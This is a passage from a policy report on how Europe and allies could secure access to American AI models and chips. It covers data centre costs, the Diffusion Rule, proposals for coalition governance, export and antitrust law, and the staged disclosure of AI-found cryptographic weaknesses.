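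The department has a separate plan, called the Silicon Highway, for checking cargo in Panama. Software would compare shipping records with customs declarations and pick out suspicious shipments, and approved cargo would clear customs faster. The department opened applications on 12 August and closed them eight days later. It described a commitment of up to $50 million, but the public listing gave estimated funding as $0. Bureaucracy Times had found no confirmed award by 17 November, though it cautions that one might exist without appearing in public records.

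If the project works, companies that ship chips through Panama would save time and American officials would find it easier to catch smugglers. Panama would keep its legal authority over customs. The department has not chosen a technical standard, so it is unclear whether Panama could later replace the American supplier without rebuilding the system.

### What a data centre near Paris costs

Some of the money for European computing goes to the American chipmaker Nvidia. The French company Mistral, for example, borrowed about $830 million to equip its site at Bruyères-le-Châtel with 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips. The law firm Gide, which advised Mistral, names seven lenders. Five are French, including the state investment bank Bpifrance, and the others are MUFG of Japan and the European arm of HSBC. Quartz gives the site's capacity as 44 megawatts.

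Mistral has not published a full cost breakdown, but analysts' estimates for similar equipment give a reasonable idea. The brokerage Bernstein put the cost of installing a rack of 72 chips at $5.9 million, with $3.4 million for computing hardware and $2.5 million for physical infrastructure, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Mistral's chips would fill about 192 racks, at a total cost of roughly $1.13 billion.

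| Cost | Estimate | Who receives most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's AI chips | $440 million (39%) | Nvidia and its Asian suppliers |
| Other computing hardware | $210 million (19%) | Mostly suppliers outside Europe |
| Building, power and cooling | $480 million (42%) | Local builders and equipment makers, some of them European |
| Electricity | Up to $58 million a year | Electricity companies in France |

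The electricity figure assumes that the site runs at full capacity all year and pays $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, the price Bernstein uses. The hardware estimate is probably low, because Bernstein's figures are for the older GB200 chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts hardware at 68% of construction costs, compared with 58% here.

Nvidia uses part of the $440 million to pay TSMC for making the chips and other companies for memory, but its profit margins are very high. Bernstein estimates that Nvidia's gross profit alone is about 29% of the cost of a data centre, which would be $330 million for Mistral's. By comparison, five years of electricity for the site would cost at most $290 million.

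The same estimates suggest that the gigafactories may need more money than the Commission has announced. At $5.9 million per rack, 600,000 chips and their buildings would cost about $49 billion, compared with a target of €30 billion, which the German broadcaster DW converts to $34 billion. Bidders could reduce the cost by choosing cheaper chips from another supplier, and prices may fall before they buy.

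### Whether the investment reduces dependence

A hospital that used a Mistral model running near Paris could keep using it during another order like the one in June. A nearby data centre owned by an American company would not offer that protection, even if it cost the same and used identical Nvidia chips. In the short term, who owns the computers and the model therefore matters more than the choice of chip.

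The chips matter more over time, because Mistral will have to replace them and Washington could then refuse an export licence. Replacing them is also expensive. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt American data centre costs about $7 billion a year if its computing equipment lasts seven years, but $13 billion if it lasts only three. Internet Policy Review's *The AI Gigafactory* warns that chips for the gigafactories could be out of date before the sites open, which will probably be no earlier than 2028. A consortium could reduce that risk by ordering its chips as late as possible.

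A European data centre with American chips therefore still leaves Europe dependent on the United States, but this dependence would take a year or more to cause harm, while the one it replaces could do so within hours. That is a substantial improvement, though Europe pays Nvidia a lot for it. It disappears if the consortium rents the whole site to an American cloud company that runs its own services there.

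The Commission has accepted that Europe depends on American chips. To follow up on the EU-US trade deal, it signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to give gigafactory consortia access to hardware. Bidders can buy from any European or like-minded supplier, and may reserve some purchases for European start-ups, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. Those few reserved purchases could give a European chip designer its first large customer, though they will not replace Nvidia.

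Giambertoni finds that private American capital is reshaping AI infrastructure in EU countries, and that how investors allocate it may rule out broader access. An investor can usually earn a faster return by leasing a new building to Microsoft for many years than by renting small amounts of computing time to universities. Governments that want universities and small companies to have access will probably have to pay for it.

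### Four ways to invest together

Governments could jointly fund a computing centre, and the gigafactory rules already allow sites that cross borders within the EU. The hardest decision would be location, because the host country gets the construction work and can inspect or seize the equipment in a crisis. CEPS's *Sanctuaries or Cathedrals* (2025) finds that the smaller AI factories are mostly outside Europe's main centres of AI expertise and not where energy conditions are best. Governments would be tempted to share out joint projects in a similar way.

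Reserving capacity in someone else's data centre is simpler. A government could pay for a tenth of a site like Mistral's, about 1,400 chips, and use those chips for research until it needed them as a fallback for hospitals. At Epoch AI's average American cost of $8.5 million per megawatt, this would cost roughly $37 million a year. The contract would need to give the government priority in an emergency, because other customers could otherwise be using the chips.

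Joint research data would cost less still. The US-UK memorandum proposes shared datasets and models for biotechnology, cancer, rare diseases and fusion energy, and would let researchers apply for computing time through the two countries' existing programmes. Each side could keep a copy of a shared dataset if the other withdrew, whereas a joint data centre stays in one country. But the plan depends on the suspended deal and would need new money from both governments.

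Finally, governments could coordinate the finance they offer to other countries. The German Marshall Fund article proposes a joint framework for development banks, export credit agencies and other public finance, so that Europe and the United States can compete with Chinese state lending in emerging markets. It argues that European and American projects are too fragmented to attract enough private capital, and recommends better coordination rather than a large increase in spending.

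Export credit agencies lend to foreign buyers of their own country's goods, or insure loans to those buyers. Suppose Kenya wants a $500 million data centre with American chips, German transformers and Japanese cooling equipment. At present it might negotiate with three agencies, each with its own checks and conditions. Under a joint framework, one agency could assess the project for all three, and each would then finance its own country's exports. Kenya would get an answer sooner and might be less inclined to take a single Chinese loan instead.

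The agencies would still disagree about whose products to promote. American officials want to sell full-stack export packages built mainly around American technology, and a German agency has little reason to finance one that contains few German parts. A joint framework would work best for projects like the Kenyan one, where several countries have something to sell.

### How many businesses use AI

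New data centres need customers, and businesses gain from AI only if they use it. National surveys from 2025 give very different adoption figures, partly because their questions differ. Adoption has probably risen since then.

| Place | Businesses using AI | What the survey counted |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 20% | Any AI use by businesses with at least 10 workers |
| Germany | 26% | Same |
| Italy | 16% | Same |
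| France | 10% (2024) | Same |
| United Kingdom | 23% | Any current use, by businesses of all sizes |
| United States | About 17% | Use in any business function in the previous two weeks |
| Canada | 12% | Use to produce goods or services in the previous year |
| Japan | 55% | Respondents reporting generative AI use in some part of their company's work |

These figures come from Eurostat and the national statistics offices, except for Japan's, which comes from a government white paper. The US Census Bureau used to ask businesses whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and about 10% said yes. In late 2025 it asked instead about use in any business function, and the figure rose to about 17%. Canada's survey question resembles the older American one, so its 12% does not show that Canada is behind. The Japanese survey gave figures above 90% for both Germany and the United States, more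 than three times what their own statistics offices found.

The EU and American figures look close, which fits the finding by EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute that European businesses use AI at about the American rate. But Eurostat's survey leaves out businesses with fewer than 10 workers, which use AI less, so including them would probably lower the EU's figure. The surveys also count a company that drafts one email a week with ChatGPT the same as one that runs its whole warehouse with AI.

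The G7 has mostly offered advice on adoption. At the 2025 summit in Canada, the leaders agreed on a roadmap for helping small and medium-sized businesses adopt AI, and announced a competition called the GovAI Grand Challenge to find ways around obstacles to using it in government. In December 2025 the G7's digital ministers followed with a blueprint for small businesses. These businesses might find the blueprint useful, but would probably benefit more from hands-on help setting up the software.

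### Energy, skills, capital and regulation

Energy limits where companies build data centres much more than it limits who uses AI. A dentist in Munich can use a model that runs in Finland, whatever electricity costs in Germany. interface's *From Chips to Grids* describes builders waiting several years for grid connections, and sites that each need hundreds of megawatts. Mistral chose Sweden for a €1.2 billion project partly because electricity there is fairly cheap and mostly low-carbon.

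Electricity prices seem to matter less than these delays. In Epoch AI's model of an American data centre, electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and makes up about 7% of the yearly cost. At 15 cents, it would make up about 12%. OpenAI's complaint about British energy costs may still be sincere, because British industrial prices are higher than that and a few percentage points can decide whether a project makes money.

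A lack of skills is probably the main obstacle for businesses that could use AI but don't. EU businesses that have considered AI and rejected it most often tell Eurostat that they lack the expertise. In 2025, 55% of the EU's large businesses used AI, but only 17% of those with 10 to 49 workers did. A small plumbing company can't spread a specialist's salary over thousands of employees, as a bank can. It also has fewer tasks for AI to do, so some of the gap would remain even if training were free.

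Chhangani and Kumar (2025), in *What drives the divide in transatlantic AI strategy?*, find that many financial institutions are still running AI pilot projects because of poor data and old computer systems. Fixing these takes money as well as skilled staff. Most businesses using AI reported cost savings of less than 10%, so a small company may sensibly wait for better results before it replaces its software.

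A shortage of capital affects the construction of AI infrastructure most. Chhangani and Kumar note that the EU's budget is only about 1% of its economic output, and that fiscal rules limit how much national governments can borrow. Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on data centres in 2025, more than twice the investment target for all seven gigafactories. Using AI takes much less capital, since a small business can pay for a monthly subscription.

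Regulation has some effect, but differences within the EU suggest that the AI Act is not the main cause of low adoption. In 2025, 42% of businesses in Denmark used AI, compared with 5% in Romania, although the Act applies in both. Giambertoni attributes most of the compliance burden to the accumulation of privacy law, rules for particular industries and national policies. A hospital that wants to use AI to analyse scans may have to satisfy all of them, so amending the AI Act alone would probably not help it much.

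If skills are the main obstacle to adoption, the gigafactories could open before enough European businesses are ready to use them. Interface's researchers have warned that the debate focuses on the supply of computing power and gives too little attention to demand. Training small businesses would bring the gigafactories more customers, and it would still be useful if the Commission built fewer sites.

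### The fall in AI shares

Plans that rely on private money became riskier in the autumn of 2026. Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Investors doubted that AI spending would earn enough and worried about how companies would pay for it, Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026).

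A company whose share price has fallen by a quarter must sell a third more shares to raise the same amount. That hurts start-ups and specialist data centre companies most, because they depend on outside money. Microsoft and Google can pay for a British data centre out of their profits, though their shareholders may press them to build less. The promises from OpenAI and CoreWeave within the £31 billion pledged to Britain are therefore probably less secure than those from Microsoft and Google.

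Lenders may also become more cautious. The banks financing Mistral's site made a limited-recourse loan, the first in Europe for this kind of equipment, according to the law firm Linklaters. If Mistral cannot repay, the banks can claim mainly the project's income and assets, and used chips would sell for less in a slump. The gigafactory consortia have some protection because governments have promised to buy part of their computing time, but most of their income would have to come from private customers, who might also be cutting back.

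Governments that want only a fallback could benefit from a slump, because data centres with too few customers would rent out chips more cheaply. A health ministry, for example, could reserve capacity for several years at a lower price.

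## What a coalition controlling access to models and chips would require

Stored weights and reserved chips limit the damage when an ally loses access to American models. A coalition like the one Amodei proposes could also make such losses rarer, but its members would first have to settle terms that the G7 leaders left open at Evian:

1. Who may join, and who decides.
2. What the coalition controls: model weights, remote access, chips, cloud computing, dangerous research findings, or some mixture of these.
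3. Whether permission belongs to a state, a company or an individual.
4. What security a user must have.
5. How officials check where chips are and what they are doing.
6. Who may withdraw access, on what grounds and with how much notice.

RUSI raises a related question about tiers of access: "with what recourse for those placed on the wrong side of the line". American officials have written detailed terms on most of the other points but have offered allies very little on withdrawal and recourse.

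### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule is the most detailed attempt so far to control access to models and chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published it in January 2025. The rule sorted countries into three groups (BIS, 2025). Companies from 18 partner countries could import advanced chips into those countries without a licence once they had signed a certificate. China and other countries under an American arms embargo could expect to be refused licences. All other countries, including 17 of the EU's 27 members, fell in between.

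Each country in the middle group had an allocation of 790 million points up to 2027, on a scale of chip processing performance. Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 15,800, so Poland could have imported roughly 50,000 of them. It could have doubled that by giving Washington security assurances. Even the smallest of the EU's planned gigafactories, with 75,000 chips, would have exceeded Poland's basic allocation.

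A company could avoid the national limit by getting BIS to approve its own data centres. Companies from the United States and the partner countries could apply once for sites almost anywhere. They had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in the United States and partner countries, and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. American companies also had to keep half of theirs in the United States. A cloud company from Poland, which was not a partner country, needed a separate approval for each country. Permission therefore depended mainly on where a company and its parent had their headquarters. American chip controls on China work the same way (BIS, 2026).

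The rule also controlled the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, notes that the rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model less capable than the best open one. This was sensible, because there is little point in refusing a company weights when it can download better ones. But it also meant that the controls would cover fewer closed models whenever someone published a stronger open model.

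BIS did not restrict remote access to models. Approved data centres could serve customers over the internet, and BIS would limit this only if it also put equivalent limits on computers in the United States. That clause would have given a European hospital more protection than it had in June 2026.

Approved sites had to meet a strict American federal security standard and undergo an outside assessment every year. Server rooms could have no windows, and sites needed either constant guard patrols or an alarm system with a 15-minute response. Operators had to report their chips twice a year. They also needed procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips, which could have put them in conflict with the Polish government if it wanted to take over a data centre in an emergency.

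BIS could revoke an approval if a company broke the conditions. If the United States or another country ended an agreement between them, companies in that other country could also lose their approvals. Neither clause gave companies a notice period, although a company with a worldwide approval had to give BIS 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new site.

Nobody knows how well the rule would have worked, because Commerce announced on 13 May 2025, two days before most of the duties were due to begin, that it would not enforce them. The law firm Pillsbury reports that Congress's audit office found a year later that the rule was still legally in effect. BIS removed most of it, including the control on model weights, only in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). For 18 months, exporters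 had to decide whether to obey a rule that officials had said they would not enforce. A coalition should require its members to formally repeal controls they no longer enforce.

### Belfield's four institutions

Under the Diffusion Rule, Washington picked its partners. Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a system in which countries could earn access through their own conduct. It has four parts:

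1. Each country regulates its frontier developers, and may eventually have to approve large training runs in advance.
2. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, sets common safeguards, checks that members follow them and helps members benefit from AI.
3. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members sell large numbers of advanced chips only to countries that follow the agency's safeguards.
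4. The United States, its allies and leading companies train frontier models together.

A Gulf state could qualify for chips under the third part by regulating its developers properly, whether or not the United States considered it an ally. The United States has no federal law of this kind, but it designs most of the chips, so the other members could hardly punish it by withholding chips.

The Secure Chips Agreement would need only a few participants at first. Belfield names the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea as the places that matter most to chip production. A registry of advanced chips could start with reports from six companies. Random audits would then check that the chips were at their registered locations.

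Officials could also estimate roughly where a chip is by measuring how long it takes to answer a coded message. A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so moving a chip 8,000 kilometres farther from the computer that sends the message would add at least 80 milliseconds to the round trip. The measurement would not reveal what the chip is calculating.

Belfield also discusses chips that need regular electronic approval to keep working. These would make smuggling much less attractive but would be dangerous for allies. If Washington controlled the approvals, it could stop a European data centre within hours, whereas an ordinary chip embargo works slowly. European governments should refuse such chips unless a shutdown would also require the host government's agreement.

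Belfield's closest comparison for the joint project is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with several allies. The computers would be in the United States, which would probably make the final decisions after consulting the others. Allies could use the resulting model remotely, or licensed organisations in each country could hold copies of the weights. In a dispute, copies would be far more useful to Europe than remote access.

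| Term | Diffusion Rule | Belfield's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 18 partners chosen by Washington | For chips, countries that follow common safeguards; for the joint project, US allies |
| What they control | Chips and the most capable closed weights | Chips and the joint project's models |
| Who gets permission | Mainly companies | Countries for chips; licensed organisations for weights |
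| Checks | Company reports and yearly assessments | Registry, audits and possibly features built into chips |
| Who can withdraw it | The US government | Member states for chips; mainly the US government for the joint project |

Belfield rates an allied project as safer and more legitimate than a private or purely American one, but as the least feasible of the three. It could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. American companies have since gone ahead without it, so allies would now be asking to join an industry that may not need their money.

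### Vetoes and defection in four older bodies

Western governments ran a coalition of this kind from 1950 to 1994, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. Its members agreed on lists of restricted goods, and any member could veto another's request for an exception. The veto stopped exceptions from weakening the embargo, but it mainly helped the United States, which usually wanted the strictest controls.

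CoCom had no way to punish cheating. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan used false paperwork to sell the Soviet Union milling machines for making quieter submarine propellers. The US Congress eventually banned the company's products for three years. If an AI coalition also left punishment to its members, the United States would probably penalize allied companies but not American ones.

The allies once made the United States back down over technology exports, in a dispute outside CoCom. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from using American technology in equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France told their companies to deliver the equipment anyway, and Reagan gave way within five months. They could do this because the factories were in Europe, so the French government could not do the same with an AI model running in Virginia.

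CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 members, each of which makes its own licensing decisions and cannot veto another's sales. A government that approves a sale of certain sensitive goods that another member has recently refused is supposed to tell the others, normally within 60 days, so the government that refused finds out only after the sale has been approved. Changing the control lists requires consensus among all members, including Russia. In 2024 the United States, Britain, Japan and others began introducing matching controls on items such as quantum computers outside the arrangement, because its members could not agree on them.

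The 48-member Nuclear Suppliers Group expects a government to consult before it sells certain items that another member has refused to sell. That would be a useful rule for chips, but the group's history shows how exceptions spread. In 2008 the United States persuaded the members to allow civilian nuclear sales to India, which has nuclear weapons and has not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China later supplied more reactors to Pakistan over other members' objections, arguing that an older agreement covered the reactors.

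In January 2026, the US government began considering some AI chip sales to China case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The conditions include testing in the United States and checks on customers and remote access. If the government granted many of these licences, other coalition members would soon want exceptions for their own companies.

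The Financial Stability Board, Carney's template for an AI board, avoids these quarrels because it does not control trade. Its members review one another's financial rules and publish the results. They also publish a list of the banks whose failure would do the most damage, and national regulators make those banks hold more capital. An AI board could publish a list of models that need special care. But a member that ignored the list would suffer only some damage to its reputation, so the board could not guarantee anyone access to models or chips.

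CoCom, Wassenaar and the Nuclear Suppliers Group were built to stop members from selling to outsiders, not to solve the problem that European customers had in June. France needs some way to block an American refusal to sell, and a veto like CoCom's would only let it block an American sale.

A realistic rule would let any member suspend access immediately for 14 days in an emergency, but require a majority of members to agree to extend the suspension. The United States would never give every ally a veto over its security decisions, nor should it, because one slow government could then keep a dangerous model online.

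The coalition could also keep a reserve of model weights, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with reactor fuel in Kazakhstan. A country that follows nuclear safeguards can buy that fuel if its normal supply fails. The coalition could store the weights of a fairly recent model in an allied country, for members to use if a suspension lasted longer than the 14 days. Developers would worry about theft, so the model would probably have to be an older one.

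### What a binding notice period is worth

An ally deciding whether to rely on such promises can weigh them against the cost of its own fallback. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a fallback costs C = €20 million a year, and that a cut-off costs L = €300 million without the fallback and M = €100 million with it. Let *p* be the yearly chance of a cut-off, and assume at most one occurs each year.

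Without a fallback, the expected loss is *p* × L. With one, the expected cost is C + *p* × M. The fallback is cheaper when *p* is greater than C/(L − M), which is 20/(300 − 100), or 10%.

Now suppose the coalition guarantees 90 days' notice. A government without a fallback could use that time to rent computers and test another model, which might reduce its loss from €300 million to €150 million. Assume that notice doesn't help a government that already has a fallback.

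| Yearly chance of a cut-off | No fallback, no notice | Fallback | No fallback, 90 days' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | €15 million | €25 million | €7.5 million |
| 10% | €30 million | €30 million | €15 million |
| 15% | €45 million | €35 million | €22.5 million |
| 40% | €120 million | €60 million | €60 million |

With notice, the threshold rises from 10% to 40%. At a 15% chance of a cut-off, the ally would build a fallback if it had no guarantee and skip it if it had one. The guarantee would cut its expected cost from €35 million to €22.5 million a year, so it is worth €12.5 million a year to this ally. The ally should not accept coalition duties that cost more than that unless it gets something else in return.

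All of this assumes Washington keeps its promise. The coalition would need an exception for emergencies, and the United States might use it often. At a 15% yearly chance of a cut-off, the fallback becomes worthwhile again if more than about 56% of cut-offs come without notice. Washington would almost certainly have counted the June order as an emergency.

One episode is also far too little evidence to estimate *p*. An ally that gave up its fallback would be easier to pressure, which might make a cut-off more likely. A cautious government would keep at least a small fallback for services such as emergency care and use the promise of notice to spend less on fallbacks for other services.

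### How a hospital network might gain and lose access

The same terms would affect individual users. For example, a hospital network might want to use a restricted model to find security flaws in its software. The network could have its head office in Belgium, hospitals in Germany and Poland, and 12,000 employees of 70 nationalities.

In January the network applies to the Belgian government and names 40 security staff who would use the model. They include an engineer with Iranian citizenship and an Indian contractor who also works for other clients. The June order would have barred any of the 40 who were not American from using the model. The Diffusion Rule was less strict about model weights, since companies with headquarters in partner countries did not need extra licences for permanent employees of any nationality. That would have covered the engineer, though perhaps not the contractor.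 If the network had moved its head office to Warsaw, it would have lost the exemption for all its staff, because Poland was not a partner country.

A rule based on passports would also cause legal problems in Europe. EU law generally forbids an employer to treat a Hungarian engineer worse than a Belgian one because of nationality, and national laws may protect an Iranian engineer too. A better rule would give permission to the network and tie each account to a named person whose background and duties the Belgian government has checked.

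In February, Belgium approves the application for two years. The developer keeps the weights and opens 40 accounts. The network must record every session, require a physical security key to log in and report a stolen key within 24 hours.

In September the developer sees someone using the contractor's account to write working attack code at three in the morning. American officials suspect that the contractor has lent the account to someone abroad, and they want to cut off the whole network. The network replies that he was testing a copy of its patient-record system at night, when the computers were free.

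Under sensible terms, the developer would suspend that one account immediately and leave the other 39 open. The network would have 48 hours to hand over its records. If the records supported the network's story, the contractor could go back to work. If officials still wanted to cut off the network, an American, a Belgian and an official from a third member would decide within the 14-day emergency period. If the US government wanted to end access for a reason unrelated to misuse, such as a trade dispute, it would have to give 90 days' notice.

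Secret evidence would make this harder, because the Americans might have intelligence about the contractor that they would not show the network. British courts sometimes handle this by appointing a security-cleared lawyer who can see the evidence and argue for the person it concerns, but cannot reveal it to them. The panel could appoint one for the hospitals.

The panel could not force Washington to comply, but the coalition's rules could let Belgium suspend one of its own duties, such as a restriction on exports to China, for as long as the United States ignored the panel. That would put some pressure on Washington, though probably too slowly to help the hospitals in the first few weeks.

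### Export law

American law makes it easy for Washington to break a promise to give notice of changes to export controls. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), points out that the Export Control Reform Act lets BIS change its rules without warning the public or asking for comments. BIS used this power to extend its suspension of controls on companies majority-owned by businesses on its restricted list. It published the extension, which was for only two months, on 9 November, the day the suspension was due to end. The Act also rules out much of the usual court review of agency decisions.

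A statement by the Commerce Department would be weak protection, partly because Commerce does not always decide alone. Its Bureau of Industry and Security says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the bureau's November rule on remote computing. Congress could make a stronger commitment by requiring notice to coalition members unless the president certified an emergency. A later Congress could repeal that law, but doing so would take time.

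Washington already gives notice of some controls. Under the November rule, data centres that were already selling significant computing power to Chinese companies had 90 days to get a licence, but Anthropic's European customers had no notice in June. Allies should have a notice period with an exception for emergencies, since Commerce could argue that a flaw in a model's safeguards is more urgent than an existing rental contract.

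European law leaves export decisions to too many governments. The EU's dual-use regulation, which covers goods with both civilian and military uses, sets a common control list, but national authorities issue the licences. The list does not appear to include frontier model weights. If the coalition wanted Mistral to refuse a customer in another country, France might first need a new national control, which the Netherlands might not copy.

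Admitting only some EU countries would also be awkward, because most dual-use goods can move within the single market without an EU licence. If the coalition trusted Germany but not Poland, EU law would usually let a company send chips from Frankfurt to Warsaw, while American law might forbid it. Admitting the whole EU would avoid that conflict, but the United States would then have to rely on all 27 national enforcement systems, including the weakest.

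### Antitrust law

Developers in the coalition might want to warn one another about dangerous customers, such as a user banned for planning a cyberattack. But competitors who agree to refuse the same customer risk breaking antitrust law, even if they have good reasons.

Even a little talk of coordination can bring a legal challenge. In September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that the companies had agreed to slow AI development and so made the subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their main evidence is Amodei's essay of 12 September and the other leaders' public replies that day. The complaint also cites Amodei's remark that such coordination would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one (Stan, 2026, *The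 AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

The plaintiffs suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under antitrust law will have to prove an agreement, and several executives can support the same idea without agreeing to anything. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on the claim.

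The coalition could reduce this risk by letting governments decide which customers qualify. Each developer would send its warnings to a public body and receive instructions from it, without discussing the customer with competitors. A company that follows a government order is usually much safer than one that follows a private agreement.

AI companies have instead asked Washington for a broad exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration thinks the companies want protection from competition. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubts that companies are sincere when they ask for regulation and antitrust exemptions together, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and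 propose another way to organise safety talks.

Controlling access probably doesn't require a broad antitrust exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) to consider, as one view, that existing antitrust principles can already recognise genuine safety cooperation. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For example, a company can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan, though a favourable answer does not stop customers from suing.

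An American antitrust exemption would not protect companies from the EU's own ban on agreements that restrict competition. The EU allows some agreements that benefit consumers, but companies must normally judge for themselves whether theirs qualifies. A transatlantic coalition would need guidance from both the European Commission and the American authorities, preferably on the same procedure for reporting customers.

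### Which allies should learn of dangerous findings

A government that withdraws access to a model cannot erase discoveries people already know about. In early December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers, medical records and military messages (Digg, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, 2026). The companies had told the US government about weaknesses their AI had found.

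The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced no pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

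The easiest choice for the United States would be to tell its Five Eyes intelligence partners, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. That would leave out France, Germany, Italy and Japan, whose banks and hospitals may use the same encryption. Intelligence agencies also have mixed motives, since they break codes as well as protect them. The agencies that help companies repair their systems have a better claim to be told first.

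Telling more people makes a leak more likely. Suppose each organisation that knows has a 1% chance of leaking the finding before engineers can fix the problem. If five organisations know, the chance of at least one leak is about 5%. If 40 know, it is about 33%. The coalition could reduce the danger by telling different people different things:

1. A small group of cryptographers from several member countries would receive the full attack and confirm that it works.
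2. The cybersecurity agency of every member able to keep the secret would learn which systems were at risk and what to use instead.
3. Software companies would receive enough detail to prepare repairs.
4. The public would learn of the weakness on a date fixed in advance, or earlier if criminals began to use it.

Even the limited warning in the second step carries some risk, because someone who learns that a method is weak can ask a powerful model to look for the flaw. But if Goldwasser is right that others will find the flaw anyway, withholding the warning protects allies only briefly and leaves them less time to make repairs.

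The small group should include cryptographers from outside the Five Eyes, because allies have reason to want independent confirmation. In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approved a method of generating random numbers that the NSA had promoted. Leaked documents later suggested that the NSA had built in a weakness, and NIST withdrew the method in 2014. A German agency would be wise to have its own expert check the mathematics before telling every bank to change its encryption.

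An AI coalition's export controls would need to exempt reports of security flaws from the start, so that the controls don't hinder repairs. In 2013 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added controls on software for breaking into computers. Security researchers complained that these could stop them from reporting flaws to colleagues abroad, and in 2017 the members exempted such reports. If a government leaked a finding, the coalition could still punish it by withholding early warnings for a year, without cutting off that country's hospitals from the models they use.
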